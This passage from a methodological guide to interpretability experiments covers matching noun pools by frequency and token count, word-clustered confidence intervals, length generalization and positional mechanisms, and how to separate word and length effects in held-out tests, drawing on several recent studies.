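| Frequency | TEST nouns are rarer, and the model itself makes more errors | TEST nouns are more common, and the easier lists hide a loss |
| Token count | TEST nouns spread over several tokens, but the component acts on one | The scorer checks only the first token and accepts another word with the same beginning |
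| Category | The direction contains something specific to foods, and TEST has only tools | Instruments tend to stand third in both phases |

Inflected forms and synonyms can lower performance even when the groups are kept intact, so two members of a group should never appear in the same list.

Word frequency can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked five Pythia models to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, was right 30.1% of the time with words from a low-frequency band and 67.0% with words from the most frequent band. This gap appeared before any component was fitted, so a study of this model with common words in FIT and rare ones in TEST could report a large drop for any component. The four larger models reached at least 92.9% in every band.

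In the same study, matching greatly reduced the number of usable words. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with 26,863 tokens that are whole words in unaccented letters. They kept only lowercase words and gave each frequency band the same distribution of word lengths, which left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth band, of very rare words, had only 97 lowercase words. Matching the other bands to it would have shrunk them severely, so the researchers analysed it separately. They wanted frequency to differ while other properties stayed equal, but a researcher who wants frequency to be equal too can use the same steps.

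Token count can be a problem with names. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that GPT-2, a small early language model, splits names such as "Beatrice" and "Bartholomew" into two or three tokens. An analysis that assigns each name a feature at one token position does not suit these names.

Before fitting anything, the researcher checks the finished pools against each other for identical strings, shared stems and words contained in other words, such as "pot" in "teapot". She also compares each noun with its nearest neighbours in the model's word representations, to catch synonyms she missed. Words from the template, such as "list" and "item", should not be in any pool. These checks require no scores, so they do not reveal TEST results early. When she scores TEST, she should also run the unchanged model on the same lists, asking directly for the third item. If the unchanged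 model fails there too, the component did not cause the whole drop.

### Which words change?

A study can change the words in its items without changing the ones that matter to the task. In the name-prediction sentences described earlier, only the names matter to the task. Munigety changed them separately from the places and objects. He had first measured how much single attention heads contribute by running GPT-2 on a sentence with different names, then replacing one head's output with its output from the original sentence. The resulting score, called recovery, is 1 when the replacement fully restores the model's preference for the original answer.

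The most important head, number 9 in layer 9, had a recovery of 1.02, and 1.07 with seven new places and seven new objects. This shows that the head does not depend on the original places and objects, but the names stayed the same.

Munigety then tried eight new names. The model still answered correctly, and he reports that the heads' contributions persisted. He also studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at a time. He had picked out ten features that responded strongly when a particular name was the answer, but none of them was the most active feature for any of the new names. Three other features were the most active instead, including one for "Anna", "Mark", "Tim" and "Kate".

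So the ten features concerned particular names, which is a defect only if someone claims that they represent the role of the answer in general. Testing with new places and objects could not have revealed this dependence on names, because removing one of the features still had nearly as large an effect as before. The study covers one small model, and its figures for new names come from eight common ones.

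In other tasks the answer words can change while the rest of the sentence stays the same. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that control grammar across 15 languages and four models. They trained a direction so that swapping the activations along it between "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" would swap the continuations "is" and "are". They then tested the same direction with "has" and "have". A direction that merely favoured the word "are" should not favour "have".

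Boguraev and colleagues also tested unrelated continuations such as "dog" and "give", where a direction for grammatical number should have little effect. For subject-verb agreement, transfer between languages was significantly stronger with the new verbs than with the unrelated words. In another construction, contrasting "I know that she saw" with "I know what she saw", the difference had the expected sign but was mostly not significant. They point to the smaller number of samples and to how they scaled the scores. The evidence that transfer does not depend on the answer words is therefore much stronger for agreement than for the other construction.

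Even there, the test leaves the subject nouns unchanged, so it cannot rule out dependence on "man" and "men". Some of the answer words also stay the same. In the German example of the other construction, the pair changes from "das" and "sah" to "das" and "fand", so "das" remains. In the running example, by contrast, the answer is always one of the listed nouns, so a new pool replaces both the answers and the alternatives.

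### Different words can yield a different component

Changing the FIT words may change which component a method finds, even if all the candidates do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with circuits, sets of connections inside a model that suffice for a task. Their method removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They chose the threshold on a mixture of words from all four bands and kept it fixed. They then extracted three circuits from each of five models for each band and for the mixture, 75 in total.

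In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands did. This could mean that the models process rare and common words differently. To check, the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. No word belongs to two bands, so these tests changed the words as well as their frequency.

Most circuits still worked, but not equally well in both directions. In the model with 410 million parameters, circuits from the two lower bands scored 96.5% on the two higher ones, and circuits from the higher bands scored 91.7% on the lower ones. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 92.1% and 71.7%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to circuit size rather than to dependence on the words used for fitting, since the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in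 the others.

In another test that supported this, they added the connections found in only one band to those that all conditions shared, and measured the improvement. Averaged over the other bands, the improvement was 81% to 97% as large as in the band where the added connections were found. These connections were useful, but hardly specific to the words in that band.

In the four-phase design, a good TEST score can show that the chosen component works with new words, but another FIT pool might have produced a noticeably different component with the same score. A claim that this component is the model's only mechanism for the task therefore needs other evidence, starting with repeated fits on different pools.

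### Moving a role or moving an answer

An intervention may appear to transfer a role, such as "third item", when it only carries an answer from one prompt to another. For example, a researcher runs the target prompt "List: plum, anchor, violin, rope. The second item is" and replaces some of its activations with those from a source prompt that has the same list but asks for the third item. If the model then outputs "violin", the inserted activations may have carried either the role or just the word.

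Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates the role from the answer with a same-answer control, which replaces the source with a prompt that has the same answer but requires a different computation. Here the new source could be "List: violin, kettle, lamp, rope. The first item is". The model should then output "plum", the first item of the target list, if the activations carry the role, and "violin" if they carry the answer. If the control favours "violin" as strongly as the original source did, the original result is no evidence for a role.

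Quirke applied such controls to attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In a Qwen model, one head looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation in time arithmetic. After Quirke switched the head off, restoring its activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Inserting its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209.

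However, a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. This same-computation control indicates that the head carried general context from the source rather than the operation. Another candidate was a small set of directions for comparison tasks. Adding these directions raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222, but same-answer controls could produce similar shifts, which counted against the candidate. Adding them also changed no answers on ten prompts where the model's leading answers were close.

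None of the heads Quirke tested transferred a computation cleanly. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and Quirke does not conclude that transferable states are absent elsewhere in the models.

Separate noun pools give an averaged direction some of the same protection. No TEST noun occurred in the FIT lists, so the direction cannot contain "violin" from FIT. If adding the direction makes the model output "violin" in TEST, the model must be getting the word from the list in the prompt. Zhou's experiment relies on the same reasoning, using names and foods that were not included in the average. A researcher who moves activations between two individual prompts has no average to dilute the source's answer, so she needs a same-answer control.

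### Counting words instead of lists

The researcher can calculate how much independent evidence she loses when many lists share a few nouns. Suppose TEST has 1,000 lists, and each of 40 nouns is the correct answer in 25 of them.

The within-word correlation expresses how similar the results for one word are. It is 0 if two results for the same word are no more alike than results for different words, and 1 if all results for a word are identical. The sum of 25 independent results has 25 times the variance of one result. If the results are correlated, each of them also shares variance with the 24 others, so the variance of the sum grows by the factor

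design effect = 1 + (25 − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 lists give about as much information as 294 independent ones (1,000 / 3.4). For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about 3 points on either side to nearly 6.

Even a correlation of 0.1 noticeably increases the spread of accuracy across words. If the words differed only by chance, their accuracies over 25 lists would have a standard deviation of 10 points. With the correlation, it would be about 18. The researcher can estimate the correlation from SELECT and use it to plan the size of TEST.

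Writing more lists with the same 40 answers hardly helps. With 10,000 lists, the effective number is about 386, and it can never exceed 400 (40 divided by 0.1). Using all 120 nouns in the pool as answers in the original 1,000 lists would raise the effective number to about 577. Psychologists have known a version of this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark argued in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy" that studies of language often treated their particular words as if they were the whole language, and so claimed more generality than their statistics supported.

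Resampling by word gives a suitable confidence interval without a formula. The researcher draws 40 answer words at random from the 40, with replacement. She includes all 25 of a word's results each time it is drawn, then computes the overall accuracy. She repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the accuracies form the interval. Resampling individual lists would make the interval too narrow, because nearly every sample would contain nearly every word.

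If she compares two components on the same lists, she should keep their results together in each draw and calculate the difference. She resamples the TEST and OOD noun pools separately when she calculates a difference between those phases, because they have different nouns.

The other nouns in a list can also affect its difficulty, and resampling by answer word doesn't account for this. One solution is to divide the 120 nouns into 20 sets of six and draw the nouns for each TEST list from just one set. Lists from different sets then have no nouns in common, and she can resample whole sets. Each set still allows 360 ordered lists of four, but the same nouns keep appearing together, and with only 20 sets the interval is only approximate.

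## What do longer lists test?

A component can work with new nouns and still depend on properties of the FIT lists, such as the number of nouns or the distance between the answer and the question. The OOD phase checks for this by using lists of 8 to 12 nouns instead of 4 to 6. Longer lists differ from short ones in several ways, and each difference tests a different alternative to the claim that the component represents position in general.

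### What changes when a list grows

Longer lists contain positions that never occurred in FIT. A probe that labels nouns as first to sixth has separate weights for each label, so it could be a six-entry lookup table that doesn't represent order and has no entry for a ninth noun. The running example doesn't test its direction on new positions, because the researcher asks about the second and third items at every length. A good OOD score would show that the direction still works for those two positions in longer lists, but not that a similar direction exists for the ninth.

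Longer lists also change an item's position counted from the end. If every FIT list had four nouns, the third noun would always be second from the end, and we couldn't tell from scores on such lists whether the component counts from the start or the end. With 4 to 6 nouns, the third is second, third or fourth from the end. With 8 to 12 nouns, it is sixth to tenth from the end, so a component that had learned those earlier positions from the end would always be wrong.

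A longer list also puts the answer further from the question. If each noun and each comma takes one token, a list of 12 puts 16 more tokens between the third noun and the question than a list of 4 does. A component that looks back a fixed number of tokens would land on a different noun. Greater distance doesn't make every task harder, though. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models a whole novel and asked which of two 50-word passages came first. Like human readers, the models did better when the passages were further apart.

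More nouns also compete for attention. An attention head scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that only the nouns matter, and that the right noun scores 3 units above each of the others. Then

weight of the right noun = e³ / (e³ + number of other nouns)

This gives 0.87 in a list of 4 and 0.65 in a list of 12. The head works the same way in both lists but passes on less of the right noun in the longer one. A component may therefore do well in short lists only because they contain few competing items.

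Finally, longer lists make guessing less successful. A noun picked at random from the list is correct 25% of the time with four nouns and 10% with ten, so lower scores may partly reflect fewer lucky guesses.

### Length generalization since SCAN

Length generalization means that a model trained on short sequences keeps its performance on longer ones. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the length split, recurrent networks were trained on commands that require at most 22 actions and tested on commands that require 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. On a random split of the commands, the networks were almost perfect, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

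Accumulated errors explain very little of this drop. Because one wrong action makes the whole sequence wrong, longer sequences would fail more often even if each action stayed equally reliable. But a network that completes 99% of 22-action sequences would then still complete about 98% of 48-action ones.

*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) describes a real case of the lookup table. Its convolutional networks learned a vector for each position, and these vectors did not generalize beyond the training lengths. Accuracy on the length split was near 0%. The same networks were nearly perfect on another SCAN split, which tested new combinations with "turn left", so their failure on longer sequences is weak evidence that they had not learned how commands combine. Success can also be ambiguous, as *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that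 SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, often struggle with longer inputs too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they failed at adding longer numbers, following longer chains of reasoning and making deductions, and others that found weak extrapolation under specific conditions. It also cites evidence that a few long examples in training can improve performance substantially. If the researcher let even a few lists of 8 to 12 nouns into FIT, the OOD score would no longer measure performance at an unseen length.

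*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models on problems of length below 20 and tests them on lengths from 20 to 60. The main task is adding two binary numbers, which ordinary transformers struggle to do at new lengths without explicit hints that index the digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so longer problems are harder even at a constant error rate per digit.

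*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on how long training sequences must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. It builds on an earlier proof that a finite threshold exists. In the settings it analyses, a transformer generalizes when its behaviour on short training sequences can "simulate" its internal behaviour on longer ones. Generalizing on more complex tasks requires richer training data.

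In 2024, Zhou and colleagues (a different Zhou) conjectured that a transformer can generalize to longer inputs if a sufficiently simple program for the task exists in RASP, a framework for describing the computations of transformers. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), which discusses the conjecture, proves that a combination of models works at a new length if each model does its own task at that length and certain other conditions hold there. It does not prove that any given transformer meets these conditions.

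Most of this research concerns whole models trained on short sequences. In the running example, the language model's pretraining data included long lists, and only the direction was fitted on short ones. A low OOD score therefore doesn't show that the model can't generalize to longer lists, and the theoretical bounds don't give a minimum length for the FIT lists.

### Position as one of three mechanisms

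An explanation of how a model works can be right for short lists and wrong for long ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found this for lists of statements such as "Ann loves pie". Earlier studies with two or three statements supported a positional mechanism, in which a model asked about Ann finds the position of her statement in the list and then reads the answer from that statement. Studies with seven statements also found this mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

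Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that models also use two other mechanisms. With the lexical mechanism, the model answers a question about Ann by finding the group that contains the word "Ann", wherever that group appears. With the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer to the answer word itself. A model needs such a pointer because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead carry a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and from there to the question.

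The three mechanisms lead to the same word on an ordinary prompt, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that distinguish them. In one pair, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers inserted the activations from the last token of the second prompt into the original one. The answer then depends on what information those activations contain.

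| Inserted information | What the model finds in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the second group | jam |
| Queried word | the group with "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that matters | the group with "Tim" | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the inserted activations might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they inserted activations from the layer used in the main experiment, but it did when they used the next layer. So in the main experiment, the model was following a pointer that works only if its target is in the list.

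In lists of 20 groups, position almost alone determined a small Gemma model's answers at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle groups. Many of the remaining answers were near misses, from groups close to the inserted position. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the last word of a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

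The researchers repeated the experiment in this Gemma model and a Qwen model with every list length from 3 to 20 groups. Position stayed effective for the first and last groups at every length, but its effect on the middle groups declined as the list grew. Probes trained on lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups also found the positions of middle groups harder to tell apart in longer lists. The pattern at 20 groups held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

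More groups also mean more text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group lists. The results still followed the number of groups much more closely than the number of tokens. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

They also fitted a formula to predict the model's probabilities for the 20 possible answers after an insertion. It combines a bell curve around the inserted position with a spike for each of the other two mechanisms. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical distributions, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula with only a spike at the inserted position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely.

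The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 makes position seem to explain less than it does, because a single spike doesn't allow for near misses. A bell curve for position alone scored 0.69, 0.84 and 0.74, depending on which word of the group the question asked for. Position therefore explains much of the behaviour, although it is imprecise.

The model can still answer correctly when its positional mechanism weakens. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently chose the right word. So a component that captures only position can fail on long lists while the model succeeds through other mechanisms. In the running example, the question gives the model a position but no word such as "Ann" to look up, so the model's own accuracy may drop more.

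### Directions for four, six and eight facts

Zhou's experiment, described earlier, adds the average change between two questions to a prompt with new words. A further version used lists of four, six and eight facts about who eats what, with the same names and foods at all three lengths. It covered every move from one fact to another, which gives 12, 30 and 56 moves for the three lengths. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered with the intended fact.

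| Facts in the list | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Random pick from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.6 | 48.4 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 21.1 | 7.2 | 12.5 |

Every model's success fell by more than half between four facts and eight. The ceiling, which uses the change computed within the tested list itself, stayed high at every length. So the models could still act on a suitable change in a long list, but the average change from other lists was suitable less often.

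The word pool also affected scores. Four-fact scores were lower here than in the main experiment, which used other names and foods. Llama scored 16 points lower, a bigger difference than the 13 points it lost when the lists grew from four facts to eight. If Zhou had used one pool for short lists and another for long ones, the effect of length would have been hard to separate from the effect of the words.

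The decline occurred even though Zhou computed new directions at each list length, so these figures do not show how a direction from short lists performs on long ones. A frozen direction from four-fact lists might do even worse on longer lists, but a comparison of activations suggests the extra loss could be small. When Zhou cut eight-fact lists short, the direction from the first fact to a later one hardly changed, unless the later fact had become the last in the list. Its median cosine with the eight-fact direction was 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction, and the vector's length changed by at most 8%.

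Success also depended on which fact the direction was meant to reach. It was highest for the first fact, at 82% to 95% in Qwen, and fell towards the middle. In eight of the nine combinations of model and list length, it rose again at the last fact. Zhou explains this curve by suggesting that later positions lie closer together in the model's activations, so a small error can make the model read a neighbouring fact.

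Suppose the model makes this mistake when noise moves the activations more than halfway to a neighbour. If half the distance is two standard deviations of normally distributed noise, the mistake occurs in about 2% of cases. Halving the distance raises that to about 16%. In the experiment, the distance to the nearest other position accounted for 82% of the variation in success within models, across 54 positions. Zhou suggests that this crowding may also explain the noisy middle positions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

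Because of the curve, average success can fall as lists get longer even if no kind of position gets harder. If success were 90% at the first fact, 50% at the last and 40% everywhere between, the average would be 55% for four facts and 47.5% for eight, because the longer list has more middle positions. This is visible in scores by position but not in an overall average.

Zhou also tested whether the direction selects a fact by its distance from the question. Filler text lengthened some facts, so order and token distance sometimes predicted different answers. In those cases, the answer matched the order more often than the original token distance, by 72 points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. The rule that counts from the end also did poorly. The spacing between neighbouring positions was predictable from their place counted from the start, but not from the end.

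### Comparing scores across lengths

To compare scores from lists of different lengths, the researcher can measure how far each one gets from chance to the ceiling:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 at the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 55% on lists of four gives (55 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.40, and a score of 46% on lists of ten gives (46 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.40. The raw score fell by 9 points only because guessing is less successful on longer lists. If the ceiling on the longer lists were 82%, the second corrected score would be 0.50, and the component would be doing better relative to what was possible.

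When the ceiling is 100%, the corrected score is the share k of cases in which a component finds the answer, assuming it picks evenly among all the nouns in the other cases. Its raw score is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the corrected score. When a phase mixes list lengths, chance is averaged over its lists. If all lengths are equally common, chance is 20.6% for lists of 4 to 6 nouns and 10.2% for lists of 8 to 12.

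For an intervention, one divided by the number of items is usually the wrong chance level. With a useless direction, the model still answers the original question, which always counts as a failure. On Zhou's longer lists, random directions succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases. All three Llama scores are below the rate of a random pick, so correcting for that rate would make them negative, even though the directions clearly had an effect. The random-direction score is the better baseline here, and the researcher in the running example should measure it separately at each length.

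Even with a probe, wrong answers may not be evenly spread. Suppose a probe always narrows the answer to three neighbouring nouns and then guesses. It scores 33% at any list length, but its corrected score rises from 0.11 with four nouns to 0.26 with ten. Narrowing ten nouns to three is harder than narrowing four to three, but the probe is no more precise. Recording how far each wrong answer is from the right position would show this.

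The correction also magnifies uncertainty when the ceiling is close to chance. If chance is 10%, a 3-point error in the raw score changes the corrected score by about 0.03 when the ceiling is 100%, but by 0.15 when the ceiling is 30%. Reports should therefore give the raw score, the chance level and the ceiling beside any corrected score.

### Is the component failing, or the model?

As in TEST, the researcher asks the unchanged model directly for the third item, to check whether the model itself fails on the longer lists. She also applies the change computed within each list, and the resulting score is the ceiling for the frozen direction. The invented scores below are for lists of 8 to 12 nouns.

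| Asked directly | List-specific change | Frozen direction | Likely reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 30% | The direction does not carry over to these lists |
| 95% | 30% | 25% | Changing this layer at this token no longer determines the answer |
| 40% | 38% | 30% | The model often cannot find the third item |

Only the first row is clear evidence against the direction. Zhou found a similar contrast between neighbouring layers of Gemma. The average change worked in 44.3% of cases at one layer and never at the next, although the change from the tested list itself still worked in 96%. In another test, with rearranged facts and questions about a different relation, the average change worked in only 0.6% of cases in Llama. This is little evidence of the average's quality, because even the change from the tested list worked in only 11.8%.

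If the direction is scored only on lists where the unchanged model is right, the short and long lists compared can differ in difficulty as well as length. For example, if the model is right on 95% of short lists and 40% of long ones, this would keep nearly all the short lists but only a minority of unusually easy long ones. Zhou keeps every case in the denominator, including those the unchanged model got wrong. The researcher can do the same for her main score and report the restricted score as well.

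### Length as a confound

A component can also score highly because the groups it is supposed to tell apart differ in length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, studied methods that use a language model's activations to flag unusual texts, such as spam among ordinary messages. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual text receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that normal texts tend to receive the higher scores.

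Spam and ordinary messages often differ in length. Saghir grouped texts into bins of similar token length and drew equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each bin that contained both. The table compares four methods before and after this matching, on spam and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules.

| Method | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
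|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

Input-D²H, which measures how the activations of a text spread and drift, went from the best method for spam to the worst. It lost nearly all of its apparent success, while Input-TV improved sharply. So length can hide a useful signal as well as produce a false one.

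Matching also changed which texts were in the test. For the trajectory radius, only 30% of the valid spam-task texts remained, and they may differ from the rest in more than length. Saghir therefore does not treat the comparison as a causal test of length. The large drop for Input-D²H shows that its original score depended on the mix of texts, and length is the most likely explanation.

The same problem could arise with lists. Suppose the researcher trains a probe at the last token to detect whether a question concerns an early or a late item, and questions about late items occur only with long lists. The probe could score perfectly by detecting the list's length. Because she writes the lists herself, she doesn't have to discard any to match the lengths and can instead ask about both an early and a late item in every list, so that length carries no information about the right label.

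## How should the out-of-distribution phase be built and used?

Several rules can give the same answers on lists like those in FIT but different answers elsewhere, so a researcher can't tell from a perfect TEST score which rule produced it. The OOD phase should therefore include items on which those rules differ. The researcher also has to decide which comparisons the phase should allow and whether she may use its scores to make choices.

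### When several rules fit the same data

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Half of the million training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested, with every closing parenthesis after the opening one it matched, as in "(())()". The other half had unequal numbers, so they could not be properly nested. A model could label all of these strings correctly by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses.

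All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of both parentheses but incorrect nesting. The lengths came from the same distribution as before, so only the arrangement was new. A model that only counts parentheses should accept all of these strings, while one that checks nesting should reject them all.

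The models formed three clusters. One accepted nearly every string and another rejected most of them. Models in the third rejected about 55%, but they were not guessing, because their answers were almost identical. They accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They could not have been using this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones.

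Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The rule appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Many other one-layer models passed through a stage with the same accuracy before they learned to count. Models with two or three layers ended up either counting or checking nesting, depending on the training conditions and chance.

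Counting fits the training data perfectly, so it is not a mistake here. Li and colleagues treat nesting as correct by convention, and a score of 0% therefore shows that the model learned the counting rule rather than that it failed to learn. In the running example, the researcher should work out in advance which noun each rival rule would pick in each OOD list. If the direction makes the model count from the end of the list, its wrong answers will follow a pattern that overall accuracy does not show.

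The study also tried to predict the models' behaviour on the new strings from their activations on familiar ones. In familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished the parts where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings, but 23% of these heads no longer made the distinction reliably there.

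The effects of interventions did not carry over well either. Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average. It had large effects on the new strings, and raised accuracy there in models with one common type of these heads. The effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Because the intervention changed all heads at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of any single head. Still, if removing a component makes no difference in TEST, the researcher can't conclude that it will make none in the OOD phase, so she has to repeat the intervention there.

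### Predicting correct answers after a shift

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, obtained a more positive result on a narrower question, which was whether the correctness of a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt can be judged from its activations. They used five tasks and ten shifts, including typing errors, names in another language and rephrased templates. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds, and one shift replaces the dollar sign with another currency symbol.

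Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, requires knowing which activations carry the intermediate result that determines the answer. It copies these activations from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model now gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt, that answer probably came from the usual computation, and the method predicts that the answer is right. For more complicated tasks, the method checks each intermediate result separately.

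Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 shifts, and its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Huang and colleagues tuned every method only on data from the original distribution, as the four-phase design requires.

The price task shows what this restriction can cost. The table gives AUROC before and after the change of currency format.

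| Method | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing final answers | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Counterfactual simulation, using the first output tokens | 0.790 | 0.624 |

A researcher who chose the method with the highest SELECT score would keep the probe and discard the method that works much better after the shift. The last row also shows that using the right activations isn't enough. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They suggest the model computes these intermediate results easily even when its final answer is wrong.

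Huang and colleagues predicted single answers, mostly from one model, and argue that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behaviour. Li and colleagues compared hundreds of models to predict which rule each one follows, and found useful predictors that did not cause the behaviour. These different settings may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about what makes a good predictor. A researcher with one direction in one model cannot look across many models for correlations like those Li and colleagues found, so she has more reason to rely on causal evidence.

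### Separating the effects of words and length

In the running example, the OOD phase differs from FIT in both the words and the length of the lists. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs scores for all four combinations of word set and list length. The invented scores below all come from the same frozen direction.

| | 4–6 nouns | 8–12 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| FIT nouns in new lists | 90% | 70% |
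| New nouns | 82% (TEST) | 50% (OOD) |

Each effect is a difference between two cells, so it has one value in each row or column:

loss from new words = 90 − 82 = 8 points in short lists, and 70 − 50 = 20 points in long lists

loss from length = 90 − 70 = 20 points with FIT nouns, and 82 − 50 = 32 points with new nouns

interaction = 32 − 20 = 12 points

On average, new words lower the score by 14 points and longer lists lower it by 26. If the losses from changing each one alone added up, the last cell would be 90 − 8 − 20 = 62%. The actual score is 12 points lower, and this extra loss when both change together is the interaction.

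The four-phase design fills only the bottom row. Comparing TEST with OOD measures the 32-point loss from length with new nouns. It can't measure the loss from new words, because both phases use new words. For that, the researcher needs an extra cell, the fresh short lists of FIT nouns described earlier. The researcher can't use SELECT nouns instead, because those influenced the choice of setting but not the directions.

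Neither the extra cell nor the fourth cell, which contains long lists of FIT nouns, uses up any nouns. Without the fourth cell, she could not calculate the interaction. She would know that the score fell by 8 points when the words changed and by another 32 when the lists also became longer, but not whether longer lists lower the score as much with FIT nouns.

The difference between TEST and OOD scores measures the effect of length alone only if the two noun pools are equally difficult. In Zhou's experiment, replacing the names and foods had a larger effect on one model's score than doubling the list length. Matching the pools for frequency, category and token count reduces this risk. The researcher can also test the model on short lists made from the OOD nouns. If it scored 76% on these, the loss from length within that pool would be 26 points, and the other 6 points of the original difference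 would come from the nouns.

### How much does the interaction mean?

New words might interact with longer lists, for example by making the direction less precise, since a small imprecision may matter more in long lists if their positions lie closer together in the activations. But the size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. An 8-point drop in accuracy nearly doubles the error rate if accuracy starts at 90%, but raises it by only about a quarter if accuracy starts at 70%.

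Log-odds are a common alternative to percentages. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.20 for 90%, 1.52 for 82%, 0.85 for 70% and 0 for 50%. If the losses from new words and length added up on this scale, the last cell would be

0.85 − (2.20 − 1.52) = 0.17, or about 54%

The actual score is only 4 points lower. Most of the 12-point interaction disappears with a change of scale, so the researcher should not describe it as a special weakness for new words in long lists. If she reports all four scores, readers can calculate the interaction on either scale. If chance levels or ceilings differ between short and long lists, she should also correct for them before comparing the effects.

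An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 1,000 independent lists in each cell, the standard error is about 2.0 points for the difference between TEST and OOD and 2.6 points for the interaction. If shared nouns make the 1,000 lists equivalent to only 294 independent ones, these figures rise to 3.7 and 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the interaction would then run from about 2 to 22 points, and this leaves aside the question of scale.

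### Two kinds of control

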